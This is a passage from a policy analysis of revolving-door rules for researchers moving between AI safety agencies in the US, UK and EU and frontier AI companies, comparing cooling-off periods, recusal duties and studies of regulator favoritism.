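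The written offer should state the post, the start date, the type of appointment and the length of any trial period, and name the offices that have approved it. None of the reports describes what Burns had in writing. A written offer would probably not have let him sue for lost stock, because US courts generally treat federal jobs as appointments rather than contracts. It would still make it harder for an office to claim later that nobody had told it about the appointee's past employer.

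The candidate could also ask her company to promise to rehire her and restore her stock if the government reverses her appointment. If the promise continues after she starts work, it would probably create a new conflict of interest, because the law treats an arrangement for future employment much like a current job. A promise that ended on her first day would avoid this conflict, but it would not have helped someone removed on the fourth day. She could instead ask for a promise that covers her first month in government, and stay out of all matters affecting the company until it ends.

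Civil service protection helps little during the trial period that many new federal employees serve. The Trump administration has also made it easier to dismiss career staff whose jobs influence policy, which might include a manager who sets a research program's direction. Protection is strongest for someone who has already completed a trial period in government. A newcomer is probably still safer in a technical post than as director, as Christiano's case suggests.

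British law requires the civil service to fill most posts on merit through open competition, so a minister would find it harder to remove an AISI researcher over a past employer. European appointments can still face political opposition, as Fiona Scott Morton's did at the Commission.

Burns had barely started, so a deputy would have had little work to continue. A deputy could have done much more when Fall left in July, because the center needed somebody who understood the tests, knew the companies' staff and had more time for the job than the head of NIST. The deputy needs approval from the same offices as the director. If the agency quietly appoints a deputy who has the same past employer as the director, the White House may remove both.

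## Rules for staff who leave for an AI company

The employers most likely to want the hypothetical candidate for her next job are frontier AI companies, including the one she left.

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which govern the jobs British civil servants take after leaving, describe three problems that can arise. An official may favor an organization she hopes to join. After leaving, she may exploit her contacts or sensitive information. Her new employer may also gain an unfair advantage from what she knows about unannounced policy or about its competitors.

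In an alignment program, the candidate could favor a company by quietly dropping a plan to test its models. She will also have read rival companies' proposals, including the rejected ones. Even if she discloses none of it, she may steer her new team away from a method because she knows a rival spent a year on it and it failed.

### Bans on jobs and bans on contact

A government can stop a former official from taking a job, or let her take it and restrict what she does there, usually by forbidding her to lobby her old office. US law relies almost entirely on limiting former officials' contact with the government. British and European rules allow both approaches.

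| | US federal agency | UK civil service | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rules keep her out of the job? | Rarely | Yes, through a waiting period of up to two years or a finding that the job is unsuitable | Yes, for up to two years |
| Does she have to ask or notify anyone first? | Generally no | Yes, if her past work overlaps with the job | Yes |
| How long do limits on contact last? | One year, two years or permanently | Up to two years, set case by case | Up to two years, set case by case |
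| Who decides? | The law sets the limits, and ethics officials advise | Her department, unless she is very senior | The European Commission |

### What US law allows

Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code limits what former officials may say to the government for somebody else. It does not stop anyone from accepting a job with any employer, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains that a phone call or email counts as a restricted contact if the former official means to influence an official decision. Sitting silently in a meeting can count too, but a social lunch or a request for a public document does not. Former officials may also advise colleagues behind the scenes, as long as they do not use confidential information.

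Two limits apply to former staff at every pay level. A former official may never represent someone else to the government on a matter involving specific parties if she worked on it personally and substantially while in office. For two years after leaving, she also may not do so on such a matter if it was only under her responsibility during her last year in office. Violating either limit can bring up to five years in prison.

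Unlike a grant application, a general plan for a research program normally does not involve specific parties, so the candidate could design a program and later discuss the program's direction with the government on her company's behalf.

The two-year limit can apply even to proposals the candidate stayed out of. In a Department of Commerce example, an official who owns IBM stock leaves an IBM contract to a subordinate, but still may not represent anyone on that contract for two years after leaving government. The same limit could apply to the candidate if her deputy handled her old company's proposals because of the one-year rule on former employers.

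Senior employees also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. An employee is senior if her base pay is at least $197,220, as of January 2026. The ordinary pay scale stops at $197,200, and the Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) contains no cooling-off period for employees below the threshold. A senior scientific post at $200,000 would pay a researcher $2,800 a year more than the top of the ordinary scale, but would subject her to the one-year ban. An agency could avoid the ban by keeping her on the ordinary scale and adding a recruitment incentive, which does not count as base pay. It seems odd for a limit on using contacts to depend on base pay, since she would have the same contacts in either post.

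Suppose she resigned from her company, sold her stock, ran the program for two years and then returned to the company. The table shows what she could do and when.

| What she wants to do | Ordinary post at $197,200 | Senior scientific post at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Start work and do research | Day one | Day one |
| Help colleagues write a new proposal, without contacting the agency | Day one | Day one |
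| Ask her old agency to fund a new proposal | Day one | After one year |
| Ask the government to extend a project her deputy handled in her last year | After two years | After two years |
| Ask the government to extend a project she chose | Never | Never |
| Use a rival's confidential proposal | Never | Never |

The "permanent" ban lasts only as long as the matter it covers, such as a three-year grant. A later application for different work would usually be a new matter, which the ban doesn't cover. While the ban lasts, the former employee can explain to a colleague what to ask for, and the colleague can call the agency.

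The scope of the one-year ban also depends on which agency the person leaves. The Department of Commerce treats NIST, which contains CAISI, as separate from most of its other bureaus. A senior CAISI scientist who joined an AI company could not lobby NIST for a year, but she could immediately lobby the bureau that controls chip exports, provided she had not worked there or on the same matter. The ban also has an exception for people who represent a university, so a professor returning to campus could ask her old agency for money sooner than a company researcher could.

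Under US law, an official who has worked on a procurement above $10 million may be unable to accept any pay from the contractor for a year. This is the closest the law comes to banning a job. It could affect a DARPA manager with large research contracts, but should not affect an NSF manager who awards grants.

### Looking for a job while in office

None of these limits covers favors an official does before leaving. To address those, US ethics law requires officials to recuse themselves during job negotiations, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* summarizes. Sending a company a résumé triggers the duty, and so does answering a recruiter with anything short of a refusal, such as "Ask me again when my term ends." If an official sends an unsolicited résumé and hears nothing, the duty lapses after two months.

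On the calendar assumed earlier, the candidate has only six months to steer her projects. If she starts talking to her old company about a job four months before she leaves, she can make decisions that affect it in only two of those six months. If she talks to three companies to get a better offer, she can't make decisions that affect any of them, which might leave her very little to do.

A candidate on leave has this problem for her whole term, because she already has a job to return to. Tech Force creates a weaker version of the same expectation from the start by promising its members access to jobs at partner companies.

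The recusal rule also depends on the employee disclosing that she has begun talking to a company about a job. It does not cover someone who contacts no companies but hopes that one will favor her later.

### The British and European rules

The UK's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, according to *ACOBA’s closure* (2025). In *Advising on exits*, Stuart (2025) announced that the Civil Service Commission, which she chairs, would take over applications from senior civil servants and special advisers. An adviser on ministerial standards now handles applications from former ministers. The Civil Service Commission's *The audit process* explains that departments still decide most cases, so an ordinary AISI researcher would apply to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

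The Rules cover civil servants below the senior grades for one year after they leave, and senior ones for two. In exceptional cases, a department can extend the one-year period to two years for a particular post. Someone below the most senior grades has to apply only if her work overlapped with the new job. It is enough that she had official dealings with the employer in the previous two years, or that she saw its competitors' commercially sensitive information. An AISI researcher who has tested several companies' models would probably meet both conditions. She should not accept the offer until she has an answer to her application.

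The department can then approve the job, delay it or attach conditions, such as staying out of one area of the company's work. Under separate Cabinet Office guidance, former officials should not work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, though exceptions are possible. Returning to a former profession counts in the applicant's favor. Both considerations could apply to the hypothetical candidate if she had run a program at AISI, so she would find it hard to predict the decision before she joined.

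ARIA's programme directors are not civil servants, so the Rules do not automatically cover them. ARIA would have to put similar limits in their contracts.

The British system is still changing. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) describes a review meant to let people move in and out of government and to make the exit rules clear when they join. The Commission published its first audit of departments in September 2026 and the review in November. Some critics want tougher enforcement. Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission called for stronger rules in July 2026.

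Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires EU staff to report any new job they take within two years of leaving, even if it has nothing to do with their old work. The *Commission Decision on outside activities and assignments* (2018) applies this rule to contract and temporary agents as well as permanent officials, so it covers the 40 or so contract agents the EU AI Office hopes to recruit in 2027.

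The Commission may forbid a job or impose conditions on it if the job is related to the person's last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests. It has 30 working days to decide, and no reply within that time counts as approval. A 12-month lobbying ban applies only to former directors and directors-general, but the Commission can impose a similar limit on anyone. It would probably forbid or restrict an investigator's move to a company whose models she had been examining a month earlier.

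A limit on contact may be enough. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual report 2018 on staff engaging in an occupational activity* (2019) describes a former contract and temporary agent who had worked there for more than 11 years. The agency told this person not to contact its staff individually about past work until 12 months after the contract ended. The EU AI Office could set the same condition for a researcher whose new job does not involve the files she handled.

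### Known moves to AI companies

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body now called CAISI, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. While she was director, the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its models. If she took part in that agreement personally, the lifetime ban would stop her from representing Anthropic to the government about it. No US office has to approve such a job, so the lack of published conditions on her move is unsurprising. Nothing public suggests that she broke a rule or favored Anthropic.

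The clearest conditions on record concern a politician, Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI in 2023. In October 2025, about 15 months after leaving office, he became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA did not stop him from taking the jobs, but it told him not to use privileged information and not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office. He said he would give the pay to charity.

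There seems to be no documented case of the EU AI Office clearing a staff member to join a frontier AI company. The two staff members known to have left in 2025 joined AISI, another public body. Researchers may well have moved from AISI to companies, but any conditions on those moves do not appear to be public.

This gap is partly due to the publication rules. British departments publish summaries for senior civil servants, and the Commission's annual reports cover former senior officials. Most of the technical staff who test AI models are probably too junior to appear in either. Publishing numbers without names would show how many leave for companies, how long approval takes and how often a department imposes a wait.

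### Do officials favor their future employers?

Some US patent examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that examiners favored the firms that later hired them, granting them roughly 13% to 18% more patents than they granted other firms. Those patents later received fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker.

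Besides favoring the firms they later joined, the examiners were more generous to other firms near their former universities, where they might plausibly have wanted to work. The favoritism was strongest when firms were hiring. These patterns fit an examiner who wants to keep several possible employers happy. They are harder to explain if examiners just join firms whose applications they have good reason to admire.

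Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, in 284 civil cases about misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. They measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed.

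Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. The prospect of a private job may have made them work harder, since winning hard cases shows employers that a lawyer would be valuable on the other side. Alternatively, the best lawyers may both win more cases and get more job offers. The study found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington, where contacts may be worth more.

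Grant-making differs from both jobs. A patent examiner can favor a company by granting it a patent, and researchers can count those patents. The candidate's most valuable favor would be a choice about the program's direction, which affects every company, so researchers would have no single decision to compare.

She would also have fewer ways to show her skill than an SEC lawyer, because her projects may not produce results until after she leaves. She could still impress a company by writing a good program plan or asking applicants sharp questions. In a field this small, she would probably damage her reputation if she funded weak work to please a possible employer. So the SEC result gives some reason for optimism, but the patent result is a better guide to how officials act when they decide on many requests from possible employers.

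An agency could not detect this kind of bias by checking the candidate's decisions. Suppose her program normally funds 30% of proposals and her old company submits 12. If her bias raised the company's chance of funding by 15%, to 34.5%, it would win about half an extra grant on average. A standard statistical test would need around 1,700 decisions on the company's proposals, and as many on others, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It makes more sense to have a second official review any decision that benefits a likely employer, before anyone knows whether she will work there.

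### How long the cooling-off period should be

British parliamentary and standards committees have proposed tougher limits. According to the Institute for Government's *The government's response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life*, they wanted a two-year ban on officials joining a company if they had been directly responsible for policy relevant to it, and a five-year limit on jobs that involve lobbying. The government rejected both as "overly broad" and worried that they would discourage movement between government and other employers. Pat McFadden, the minister who closed ACOBA, complained that even the existing system was slow and put people off government jobs, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Apparently no study has examined how such rules affect recruitment of AI researchers, but it is easy to estimate what the hypothetical candidate would lose.

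Suppose the government makes her wait before doing any work for her old company. The company would have paid her the assumed $350,000 salary and, say, $400,000 in vesting stock each year. The agency can reduce her loss by continuing to pay her $200,000 a year.

| Waiting period | Pay and stock she misses | Cost to the agency of paying her | Her remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $187,500 | $50,000 | $137,500 |
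| 6 months | $375,000 | $100,000 | $275,000 |
| 12 months | $750,000 | $200,000 | $550,000 |
| 24 months | $1,500,000 | $400,000 | $1,100,000 |

The researcher already loses $1.5 million by resigning to join the government, and an unpaid two-year wait before she could join an AI company would double that loss. Few people would accept this, and those who did would spend as long away from research as they had spent in the government job. Paying her salary during the wait would still leave most of the loss.

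A short wait before joining an AI company removes much of the value of what a former official knows about research, because alignment research moves quickly. A rival's unpublished plan may be public or obsolete within six months. Her knowledge of people lasts longer. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so access was much of what clients paid for. If a quarter of an agency's staff leave each year, as at DARPA, 56% of her former colleagues would still be there after two years.

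One reason to make limits on contact longer than limits on jobs is that contact limits deter researchers less. A researcher who can't call her old office for two years loses very little, because the company has other people who can. The same rule would seriously burden a lobbyist, which is roughly its purpose. A two-year ban on working for the company would deter the researcher far more and protect the government only slightly better.

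A sensible policy might require a program manager to wait three to six months, with pay, before joining a frontier AI company, and bar her from lobbying her old agency for two years, whatever her pay grade. The pay would let her postpone her job search until she had left, so she could keep making decisions until the end of her term. Under the British Rules, departments should first look for other work for the person to do during a waiting period, and may then consider paying them. The program manager could spend the wait writing handover notes for her successor, without access to new proposals.

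The agency should put these terms in the original offer. A recruit who learns about a six-month wait before she resigns from her company can negotiate her return around it or turn down the government job. If she learns about it in her last month at the agency, the agency may get the same protection, but her former colleagues at the company will hear about it and be harder to recruit.
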